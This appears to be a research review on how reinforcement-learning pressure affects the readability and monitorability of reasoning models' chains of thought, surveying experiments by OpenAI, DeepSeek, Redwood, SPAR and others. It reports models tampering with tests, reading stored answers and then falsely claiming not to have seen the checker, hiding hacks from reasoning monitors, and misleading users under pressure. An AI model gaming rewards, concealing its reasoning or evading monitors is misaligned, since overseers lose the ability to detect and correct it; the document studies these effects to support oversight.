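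The benefit may not extend to other languages either. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The model reasoned in the language of the question when that was English or Chinese, but often did not when it was Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. DeepSeek acknowledges that it optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and that R1 may reason in English when a question is in another language.

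### Decoding settings inside the training loop

During RL, the temperature affects which attempts the model writes, and training then reinforces the successful ones. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of the AI safety research programme SPAR, trained two Qwen models distilled from R1 (1.5B and 7B) on mathematics problems. It varied the temperature, the length budget and the pressure to stay close to the original model.

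At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for spreading probability over more tokens, the 1.5B model wrote more and more nonsense on school word problems, but its accuracy held steady or rose. In one problem, Carrie wants an $800 phone, can trade in her old one for $240, and earns $80 a week. The model correctly subtracted 240 from 800, divided 560 by 80 and answered 7 weeks, but it wrote strings of foreign characters and programming terms between these steps.

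A small rise in temperature can make a model produce much more nonsense. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 99% and divides the other 1% equally among 10,000 nonsense tokens. Nonsense makes up 1% of its tokens at a temperature of 1, 20% at 1.3 and 50% at 1.5. If an attempt full of nonsense still reaches the right answer, RL makes all its tokens more probable, including the nonsense ones.

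Training at a temperature of 1.5, this time without the bonus, caused the model to write nonsense. After about 64,000 problems, it still wrote some when the researchers sampled from it at a temperature of 1. In its solution to a problem about planting walnut trees, stray tokens replaced filler such as the opening words of sentences, but the sum (4 + 6 = 10) stayed readable. Some tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate training runs.

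The researchers concluded that the model had learned to ignore the nonsense, because the steps needed for the answer were nearly always in plain English. They didn't retrain a model on traces without the nonsense, which would be a better test. They warned that a model might start to use such tokens in a longer run, and one commenter expected that to happen by default.

The temperature of 1.5 is unrealistic, and at 1.3 the researchers saw little or no nonsense. But DeepSeek had a similar problem with a much larger model. It lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 for R1's second round of RL because higher values led to incoherent text. A token limit can also create pressure towards shorter reasoning during training. In the runs by Yeo and colleagues that rewarded only correct answers, the limit eventually held down the length of the reasoning, even though the reward had no length term.

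The SPAR researchers also changed the KL term, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Developers normally penalise this distance to keep training stable. When the researchers rewarded it instead, the model often solved the problem in clear English and then added a long tail of junk, in one case the characters "!$" over and over. This was the easiest way to move away from the reference model without losing the reward for a right answer. When they asked a model why it had repeated something, it restated the solution and gave no real explanation. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, the models often stayed readable throughout, probably because they rarely wrote any junk for the reward to reinforce.

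In the length experiments, the prompt gave the 7B model a token budget, and the reward fell with every token above or below it. After training on 8,000 examples with budgets of 10 or 500 tokens, the model used about 270 tokens when the budget was 10 and got 86.5% of those problems right, compared with 88.8% when the budget was 500. With 500 tokens to fill, it sometimes made up a "Problem 2" and discussed that too.

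A tighter budget and longer training had a worse effect. After about 30,000 examples with a budget of 50 tokens, the model had mostly stopped calculating and was adjusting the length of its text to exactly 50 tokens. In one problem, A runs 200 metres in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds, and the task is to find the distance between them. B runs at 200/25 = 8 metres per second, so the answer is 56 metres. The model wrote that the speeds were known, then gave the result as 14 metres three times in slightly different words.

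The researchers also tried lowering the budget gradually and not penalising small deviations. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The model now tended to list its planned steps in the reasoning and carry them out in the answer.

None of these budgets produced compressed reasoning that worked but was unreadable to people, the outcome Korbak and colleagues worry about. The SPAR researchers find this somewhat reassuring, though small models trained on easy mathematics may be unable to invent such a code. One commenter had a different result when training a model to forecast events. The task was too hard, so the reasoning kept getting shorter, and the commenter added a penalty for straying too far from 1,000 tokens. The model then began to write "gobbledygook", such as a sentence about Nintendo "raising a demand anticipation". The commenter had deleted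 the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it fits the other cases in which a model was rewarded for writing more than it usefully could.

### Repaired or moved?

A penalty repairs the reasoning mainly when the model has something better to write. R1 could express most of its reasoning in one language, and the models trained with GEAR could learn which passages to use, so the fault went away with little or no loss of accuracy. If a model can't solve a problem, penalising its loops can make it stop looping, but it then has to guess, pad with new wording or move its work elsewhere.

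All these studies tested the trained models without the penalty, so the changes do persist after it is removed. None altered the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, or measured how well a monitor could predict behaviour before and after training. There is therefore fairly good evidence that form penalties can make reasoning tidier and sometimes more efficient, but their effect on oversight is mostly unmeasured. Using a language model to judge readability doesn't solve this problem. The SPAR researchers mention an earlier project in which models easily learned to fool such judges during RL.

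### What developers report

Several developers of open models have said that they optimise the reasoning text directly. Their reports from 2025 describe the following:

| Model | Pressure on the reasoning during RL |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | A reward for language consistency; a safety reward model that reads the reasoning |
| MiniMax-M1 | Heavy training against a reward model that scores the reasoning |
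| Kimi K2 | A strong length penalty, which leaves at most a paragraph of reasoning |
| Qwen3, GLM-4.5, Llama Nemotron | Unclear whether the reward models read the reasoning |

MiniMax's reward model gave long responses higher scores, and M1 learned to exploit this. The developers had to watch for such exploitation during training and recalibrate the reward model whenever it happened. For R1, DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward model only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but applied the safety reward model to the reasoning as well. Several developers also filter the example traces they train on before RL, for instance to remove mixed languages or incomprehensible text.

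Emmons and colleagues found R1's reasoning highly legible, but DeepSeek had trained R1 on examples selected for readability and rewarded it for staying in one language. Their result therefore can't show that reasoning stays readable when RL rewards only the answer. R1-Zero's training was closer to that case, and DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's reasoning as hard to read.

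## When do training penalties make reasoning less honest?

A penalty is most likely to make reasoning less honest when it punishes a model for mentioning a behavior that the rest of the reward still encourages. The model can then keep its reward by continuing the behavior without mentioning it. Penalties on loops and mixed languages usually don't create this conflict, though some of the text they remove may carry information.

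### When the penalty and the reward conflict

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when its code passes a set of tests. If it works honestly, it succeeds 30% of the time. It can also tamper with the tests, which always works. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend. The developer then adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and withholds the reward if the reasoning mentions tampering:

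| What the model does | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tampers and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

At first, the penalty may work well. If the model nearly always writes down its plan to tamper, the penalty means that honest work earns more reward on average than tampering. But suppose the model tampers without mentioning it in one attempt in 1,000. When training compares 16 attempts at a time, only 1.6% of the groups contain such an attempt. Unmentioned tampering still earns the full reward each time, so training gradually makes it more common.

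A loop in the reasoning earns no reward by itself, so a model loses no reward when it stops looping. But a penalty on loops can conflict with the reward if another part of the reward encourages them. For example, the length reward that Yeo and colleagues used rewarded long wrong answers, so under a penalty on exact repeats, a model could still gain reward by padding those answers with new wording.

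Odd text can also carry information. During o3's training, words such as "watchers" increasingly referred to whoever might be checking the model. A penalty on unusual vocabulary would have discouraged the model from writing about the checker, whether or not it still took the checker into account, and a monitor would have lost a useful sign.

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner et al., 2026) examines when developers can safely optimise a chain of thought. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites it for the finding that reasoning can become obfuscated when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output.

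### What happened when OpenAI penalised the reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, ran the experiment that began this line of research at OpenAI. They first measured how many hacks a monitor catches when the model isn't trained against it. GPT-4o monitored a more capable reasoning model during RL on coding tasks. The model had found two hacks that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests. A monitor given the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of these hacks, while one given only the actions and final outputs caught 60%.

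The researchers then trained a less advanced model to repair small codebases. They told it in the prompt not to edit the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. One version of the model earned its reward by passing the tests. The other also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought.

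Without the monitor in the reward, the model cheated more and more often, but its reasoning was open about it. By halfway through training, the monitor caught nearly every case. The model trained with the monitor in the reward wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less. However, it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor eventually caught almost none of it because the reasoning looked like ordinary work on the problem.

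A developer who had only the monitor's reports would have concluded that the penalty had ended the cheating. Baker and colleagues could tell that it continued because they had built tasks in which a program could detect it. They expect that developers often won't have such a check on harder tasks, and so won't know when to stop training.

The same monitor did less damage when it was used to filter solutions instead of as a training penalty. The researchers sampled up to 32 solutions from each version and kept the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised version gave more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one and no more cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through, its accepted solutions began to include many more cheating ones, while the rate for the unpenalised version stayed low. Later, however, the unpenalised version cheated so often and so openly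 that the monitor frequently rejected all 32 of its attempts.

The hacks in this experiment were simple, and the monitor couldn't see the model's actions. Baker and colleagues point out that more complex hacks may be hard to carry out without reasoning about them in the text. They expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

They advise developers not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought, even if this means a slightly weaker model or higher running costs. If a company doesn't want users to see harmful text in the reasoning, it can show them a summary from a separate model and leave the original alone. They also list weaker pressures that deserve study. A length penalty might push reasoning out of the text, although they had not seen this happen. Even repairing only the training tasks that a monitor flags could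 slightly favour hacks that the monitor misses.

### Penalties on the answer can spread to the reasoning

One response to this result is to let the training reward judge only the final answer and keep the chain of thought out of it. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, show that this can still change the reasoning, by two routes:

- **Shared weights.** The same model writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to write safe-looking answers can make all its text look safer.
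- **Conditioning.** The answer follows from the text before it. Safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, so training rewards that reasoning too.

As an example of the second route, suppose that a penalty of 0.5 applies whenever the answer mentions a shortcut. The answer mentions the shortcut 80% of the time when the reasoning does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The average penalties are then 0.40 and 0.05, so reasoning that omits the shortcut gets 0.35 more reward on average, even though the penalty applies only to the answer.

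An earlier note from the same team, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), describes the effect in the small model Qwen3-4B. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector and briefly explain its answer. When the researchers penalised the word "detector" in the answer, the word could disappear from the reasoning too.

In another experiment, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had altered the stored answer, so the model could pass only by reading or changing that program. They penalised the phrase "ground truth" in its explanations. The phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too, but the model kept reading the stored answer and passed as often as before. It usually wrote "answer" instead, which any reader would understand, so this is weak evidence of concealment.

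The researchers therefore stopped banning the phrase and instead used a language model to penalise explanations that mentioned reading the checking program. The reasoning began to mention this less often too. In many responses, the model being trained claimed that it couldn't see the program, even though it had read it earlier in the same turn. The pass rate was 82.6%, compared with 93.8% without the penalty. But in a run four times as long, the pass rate was 87% and the reasoning mentioned the program even less.

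A commenter on the note objected that the task was artificial because the model could succeed only by cheating and needed little reasoning to do so. Another expected the effect to be weaker in larger models, which may distinguish more sharply between reasoning and answers. In the experiments, the model left out something it didn't need to write down, rather than writing it in a secret code.

The note suggests using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so that they share no weights. In the detector puzzle, this sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs. One of the researchers proposed a remedy for the second route in the comments. In a simple RL algorithm, the update to the model is the reward multiplied by a direction for the reasoning, *g*_CoT, plus the same reward multiplied by a direction for the answer, *g*_out. With a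 task reward and a penalty, this gives

$$\Delta = (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{penalty}})\,g_{\text{CoT}} + (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{penalty}})\,g_{\text{out}}$$

The proposal removes the penalty from the first term:

$$\Delta' = r_{\text{task}}\,g_{\text{CoT}} + (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{penalty}})\,g_{\text{out}}$$

In the example above, reasoning that omits the shortcut would then lose its 0.35 advantage. But if the two parts still share weights, a change to the answers can affect the reasoning, so this remedy would also require separate models.

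Drori and colleagues then tested two mitigations, one for each route, and got a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with regular training. Developers who penalise only answers can therefore reduce the side effects on reasoning, but they have to design the training to do so.

### Reasoning can mislead without any penalty

Yan and Hewitt applied no penalty to the reasoning and used no monitor in training. They simply rewarded models for something other than what the prompt asked for. They trained three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron, on three tasks:

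| Task | What the prompt asks for | What the reward pays for | Outputs that hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Judging | Fair scores for two responses that people liked equally | Favouring the one from Gemini over the one from Claude | 98% |
| Coding | A correct program | Passing some of the tests but not all | 62% |

Control models trained on the correct rewards hacked in 5% of cases on average. A monitor, GPT-5.6-luna, read the reasoning of the models trained on the faulty rewards and flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the length task, a model could plan to stay within the limit and then write three times that much. On the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. Some coding runs ended with reasoning as short as "Output code".

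GPT-5.6-luna, a better monitor than GPT-4.1-mini, did somewhat better on length and coding but no better on judging, where the reasoning contained nothing for it to find. The result also didn't depend on a direct contradiction between the prompt and the reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, the average monitorability score hardly changed (0.21 to 0.19).

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's experiment, where the unpenalised model's reasoning described its cheating very openly. The difference may be in how much planning the hacks need. Editing a test takes a decision and several actions, so planning it in the text is useful. A model can learn to write too much or to prefer Gemini without any planning. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the models kept reasoning about the prompt while training changed what they did afterwards, and nothing rewarded them for hiding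 the change.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what the reward pays for. Since a developer may not know this, their method infers it from a first training run:

1. Every 10 training steps, save the model's attempts at 50 held-out prompts, along with their rewards.
2. Choose the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and have a language model write eight possible descriptions of the reward.
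3. Put each description in the untrained model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. Train again from the start. Include the description in the prompt for half the attempts, but update the model as if the prompt had never contained it.

The last step teaches the model to mention the description on its own. One description for the length task correctly stated that responses earned a high reward for exceeding a limit of 1,351 words. After the second training run, the monitor flagged 85% of hacks instead of 18%.

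The researchers score monitorability in two ways, both based on g-mean², introduced earlier. The first asks whether the monitor detects a hack in a particular response, and the second whether it can tell that the model's training used the faulty reward. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

| Task | Detecting a hack: before / after | Detecting the faulty reward: before / after |
|---|---|---|
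| Length | 0.21 / 0.47 | 0.32 / 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 / 0.38 | 0.02 / 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 / 0.25 | 0.17 / 0.82 |
| Average | 0.13 / 0.37 | 0.17 / 0.59 |

The average gains are 24 and 42 points. They differ most on coding because a program that fails every test doesn't count as a hack. If the model writes in its reasoning that it will produce a buggy program, and the program is too buggy to earn the reward, the first score counts the monitor's flag as a false positive.

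The method reveals hacking more than it reduces it. Models still hacked in 79% of cases after the second run, down from 87%. The method also raised some false alarms. On the judging task, the correct reward favoured a tie, and the inferred description given to the control models included an instruction to aim for one "regardless of response quality". The monitor then flagged models that were doing what the developer wanted.

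The description may be as useful to the developer as to the model. If it correctly identifies a fault in the reward, the developer can fix the reward before training again, which deals with the cause. Training the model to mention the fault makes more sense when the developer can't fix it or isn't sure the description is right.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Both OpenAI's result and Yan and Hewitt's suggest that reasoning becomes less informative unless training keeps it connected to the output. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a reward for keeping the two connected. They argue that developers can train for monitorability, and that it need not collapse whenever training puts pressure on the reasoning.

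Their reward estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. For a prompt *x*, the model makes 16 attempts, each with reasoning *z* and an output *o*. The program then compares how probable an output is after its own reasoning with its average probability after all 16 pieces of reasoning:

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)\right)$$

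Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15 pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.14, and the estimate is log(0.8/0.14), or about 1.7. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every piece of reasoning, the estimate is 0. A model that writes a genuine-looking solution and then gives the same hacked answer regardless therefore receives none of this reward. The program also adjusts for the length of the output and caps the reward.

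The researchers tested it mainly on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in three settings where hacking was easy. In the first, a program had to pass two visible tests, and a hidden third test checked whether it worked more generally. In the second, a mathematics checker accepted the right answer or any negative number. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into the proof language Lean, and the reward checked only whether the result compiled, so an empty statement could pass.

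On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the reasoning became misleading even when the reward depended only on the output, which agrees with Yan and Hewitt. Adding a penalty from a monitor that read the reasoning made this worse on all three tasks. On the first coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then returned to cheating as the monitor stopped catching it. Baker and colleagues found the same pattern.

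With the mutual-information reward added, the monitor stayed accurate despite the penalty. The model unlearned hacking on the coding task and never learned it on the mathematics task. On the Lean task, hacking fell substantially but didn't stop. The method used no labels showing which outputs were hacks, but on the coding and mathematics tasks the monitor's final accuracy came close to that in a comparison run that used them.

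The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini grade the final models' reasoning by the method of Emmons and colleagues. Legibility was at least 3.9 out of 4 for every model, including those whose reasoning misled the monitor. Coverage, which is how completely the reasoning explains the answer, varied much more:

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
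| Task and monitor penalty | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor penalty and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Judging reasoning by its appearance is risky. On coding and mathematics, the monitor penalty raised coverage but made the monitor less accurate, so the reasoning looked more complete while revealing less about the hack.

A high mutual-information score doesn't guarantee monitorability either. For a given prompt, the information splits into two parts, where "property" stands for whatever the monitor looks for, such as cheating:

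$$I(\text{output};\,\text{reasoning}) = I(\text{property};\,\text{reasoning}) + I(\text{output};\,\text{reasoning}\mid\text{property})$$

Only the first part helps the monitor. A reader could predict every variable name in a program from the reasoning without learning whether the program cheats. In practice, the score and the monitor's accuracy usually rose and fell together under the monitor penalty on the coding and mathematics tasks, but they were only weakly related on the Lean task.

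### Training a model to disclose influences

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, researchers at Yale took the more direct approach of training models to explain in their reasoning how an addition to the prompt affected them. They built pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an added influence such as a suggested answer, extra evidence, a reason to underperform or an incentive to deceive, and used three separate training methods.

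In the first method, a copy of the model received private guidance on describing the influence clearly and wrote example responses. The researchers filtered these and fine-tuned the model on them without the guidance. In the second, the model learned from its own responses, with a copy that had the guidance scoring each token of the reasoning.

The third method was RL. One call to a judge model checked whether the answer followed the influence, and a separate call checked whether the reasoning openly gave it as the reason. The rewards were:

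| | Reasoning credits the influence | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the influence | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not follow it | −2 | 0 |

This removes the conflict in the tampering example, since a model now gets more reward for mentioning the influence than for omitting it. But the model gets no reward for resisting, so when the influence is a reason to deceive, training might also make the model give in more often.

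The team trained three models and tested them with three monitors, none of which was the judge used in training. All 27 combinations of method, model and monitor improved on their version of the g-mean² score, by 0.01 to 30.5 points out of 100. The largest gain came from RL on Mistral Small 3.2, whose score rose from 45.8 to 76.3 with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor.

Because the usual score is lenient, the team also calculated a pessimistic one. In the earlier example of a hint towards option D, a monitor gets a perfect usual score for flagging 71% of the D answers. In the worst case, the hint caused all the unflagged D answers, and the monitor has caught only about 58% of the hint's effects. The pessimistic score, which assumes this worst case, still rose in 26 of the 27 combinations, though the two scores moved in opposite directions for some individual tasks.

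In one test prompt, an app was advertised as protecting privacy although it collected user data, and a product manager risked losing downloads and a promotion by failing to promote privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its reasoning that it had to refuse to deceive users, then told them that the app protected their data. After training with each of the three methods, it still promoted privacy, but in its reasoning it connected this to the pressure in the prompt. The monitors flagged the original reasoning in 1 of 12 judgments and the reasoning of each trained version in all 12.

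### More faithful, or only easier to monitor?

The gains in *Learning to Be Monitored* carried over to three monitors that were not used in training. But the researchers say the higher scores don't establish that the reasoning is more faithful. A model may have learned to mention any influence in its prompt in a way that monitors recognise, without those mentions affecting its decision. The privacy example does show that the reasoning became more consistent, because it now agrees with the answer. The researchers didn't test whether the models stay open when a prompt asks them to conceal something.

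The mutual-information reward offers better evidence that the reasoning matters, because its formula includes a kind of alteration test, measuring how much less probable an answer becomes when another attempt's reasoning replaces its own. But Anwar and colleagues note that reasoning could pass this test by explaining an answer after the fact or just quoting it.

To see whether a model would exploit this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA and told it how the reward worked. The share of traces that stated the answer at least twice was 3.8% with the ordinary prompt, 55.1% when the prompt explained that the reward favoured predictable answers, and 26.0% when it described the formula and how to exploit it. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces, and the researchers saw no meaningful change in the estimated information. Repeating an answer adds little to the reward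 if the other attempts reach the same answer. Still, the model's writing changed a good deal when the prompt described the reward, so developers who use this method should check for copying.

In another test, Yan and Hewitt gave the reasoning of their hacking models to the original, untrained model and let it write the output. On coding, reasoning from the models trained with a description made it hack 28 percentage points more often than reasoning from the models trained without one, so the added text was informative enough to change another model's behaviour. On the length task there was almost no difference, because reasoning from the models trained without a description already listed so many topics that it led to long responses, even though it didn't mention the reward. Reasoning can influence a behaviour without revealing it to a monitor, so testing its influence can't replace testing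 whether a monitor can detect the behaviour.

### Accidental training on the reasoning

Companies can accidentally put training pressure on the chain of thought. In its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, the reasoning was also passed to preference models, which score how good a response is. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

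Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes two earlier cases. In one, a separate error exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning to oversight, less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to oversight during training, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on avoiding this.

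Redwood argues that a simple check would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is about 1%. An automatic check that changes only the reasoning and tests whether the reward changes would work better there. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

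The reward code had access to the models' reasoning but may have ignored it, so the exposure doesn't show that the reasoning was penalised. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the exposure changed the models, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the effect on Mythos Preview's reasoning was significant. Anthropic reports that replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance on mathematics. This is good evidence against a hidden code in its mathematical reasoning, but a paraphrase test can't detect anything the model never wrote down.

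In a test where models have to complete a secret side task, Mythos Preview succeeded without detection in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected this kind of ability. The comparison can't isolate the error's effect, because Mythos Preview is also more capable than the earlier models.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the text than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. He also guesses that these accidents are not the main cause. A more likely cause is spillover from training on outputs, since Claude models don't separate thinking from answering very sharply. Habits may also pass from one model to the next, because Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, going back to models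 trained with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

The problem continued in later models. According to a news summary from the brokerage Webull, Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and introduced controls meant to bring this below 0.1%. This matters for Anthropic's wider safety case, which the blogger thezvi (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, partly because they are bad at keeping things out of their reasoning. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if it were wrong about covert abilities.

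OpenAI made a similar mistake when it let some of the language models that graded its models during RL see the reasoning of the models they were grading. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) discusses OpenAI's evidence on the effects. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grades and that monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

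Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence that the accident did little harm, and says it removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. A rare but important change is still possible. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those and got a lower grade each time, that would involve only about 15 of every million attempts, too few to show up in the average grades or the monitorability score. In a very large training run, they might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood thinks this kind of suppression is unlikely, at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's experiments on how much training it takes to change a model's reasoning looked at other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds.

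## Can training make readable reasoning the default without penalties?

Instead of penalising bad reasoning, developers can train the model to reason well by default before RL begins. RL can only reinforce text that the model writes, so a model that starts with clear and varied reasoning gives RL better text to reinforce. In a small artificial task, a change to the training data eliminated one kind of loop. The evidence for large models is weaker, mainly because developers who trained for readable reasoning before RL have usually also put other pressure on the reasoning.

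### Three ways to set a prior

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning on readable worked traces before RL. Developers can also filter the traces they use in midtraining or fine-tuning, for instance by dropping those that loop, mix languages or contain nonsense.

The third method is the KL term mentioned earlier, which acts during RL and holds the model near a reference, usually an earlier copy of itself. If the reference gives a piece of text the probability π_ref and the current model gives it π, the version that DeepSeek used is

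$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

*D* is zero when the two models agree. If the text has become 100 times as probable as it was under the reference, *D* is about 3.6. DeepSeek multiplied the term by 0.001, which reduces it to about 0.004, while the advantages that drive training are often around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of training. A KL term like this slows a model's drift but hardly limits how far it can drift overall.

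Penalties apply to text the model generates, so RL can find outputs that avoid them. Supervised training uses fixed examples, and once the model imitates them, departing from them doesn't improve the training objective. A KL term is formally a penalty, but it applies to any departure from the reference model, regardless of content.

These differences are only a matter of degree. Suppose a developer samples traces from a model, keeps the good ones and fine-tunes the model on them. The update is

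$$\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{trace } i \text{ kept}]\;\nabla \log \pi(\text{trace } i)$$

Fine-tuning on the traces a filter keeps is also the update the simplest RL algorithm makes when those traces get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. RL repeats this update thousands of times with new attempts, while a developer may filter only once or twice.

One round can still do harm if it filters traces by what they reveal about the model's behavior. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 traces are honest, 180 cheat openly and 20 cheat without mentioning it. Dropping every trace that mentions cheating leaves 820. The share of cheating falls from 20% to 2.4%, but a monitor that reads the reasoning could have found about 90% of the original cheating and can find none of what remains. Filtering out loops or mixed languages is much less risky, because those faults seldom reveal what the model is trying to do.

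### Later RL can undo a prior

In supervised training, the loss rises when a model departs from the wording of its examples. If the probability it gives the next word in an example falls from 90% to 1%, the loss on that word rises from 0.1 to 4.6. When RL rewards only the answer, a model can start using a word with a new meaning and still get the same reward.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a model's language drift without limit, while supervised fine-tuning doesn't. In their experiments, drift arose when RL had to teach the model a new kind of reasoning that could not be elicited from the base model. A model's initial tendency to reason readably may therefore last on familiar tasks but not on those where RL adds the most.

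Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. They take this to suggest that developers at the frontier can't make reasoning easier to monitor during such training without losing performance. The loss may be small for some constraints, though. When DeepSeek tested its reward for staying in one language on a small model distilled from R1, performance fell only slightly.

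*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) measured a different kind of drift, in a model that finds objects in images and draws boxes around them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning, then ran 500 steps of RL that rewarded only the position of the box. The share of correct boxes rose by 1.4 percentage points, but the share of cases in which the model drew the right box and named the wrong kind of object also rose, from 4.01% to 4.98% of 10,000 test cases. That increase is small but too large to be chance. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning therefore didn't prevent the mismatch. Finding out whether it reduced the mismatch would take a second run without that fine-tuning.

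### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised examples of reasoning because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek thinks the mixing may come from the base model, which was trained mostly on text in those two languages.

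For R1, DeepSeek began with a "cold start", a round of fine-tuning on a few thousand readable traces. It made them as follows:

1. R1-Zero attempted thousands of varied problems several times each, at a temperature of 1.
2. Programs kept the attempts that had correct answers and a readable format, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style.
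4. DeepSeek-V3 used those as models for rewriting the others, and translated any reasoning that wasn't in the language of the question.
5. People checked the results.

The solution steps thus came mostly from R1-Zero, and the wording from people and another model. After a first round of RL, DeepSeek fine-tuned again on about 600,000 reasoning traces from the new model and 200,000 other examples. It kept only reasoning traces that were correct and had no mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. A second round of RL completed R1.

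The scores at each stage show what the change of style may have cost:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL | After second fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

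The cold start immediately improved instruction-following and programming but lowered the science and mathematics scores. R1 eventually passed R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%), but not on GPQA or the Chinese olympiad. Readable reasoning may be less effective on those two benchmarks, or the later stages may have trained the model for other things. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential that human habits of thought would limit.

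Both rounds of RL also rewarded R1 for staying in one language, so it isn't a clean test of a prior. The table reports performance, not readability, so we can't tell from it how much the examples improved the text and how much the reward did.

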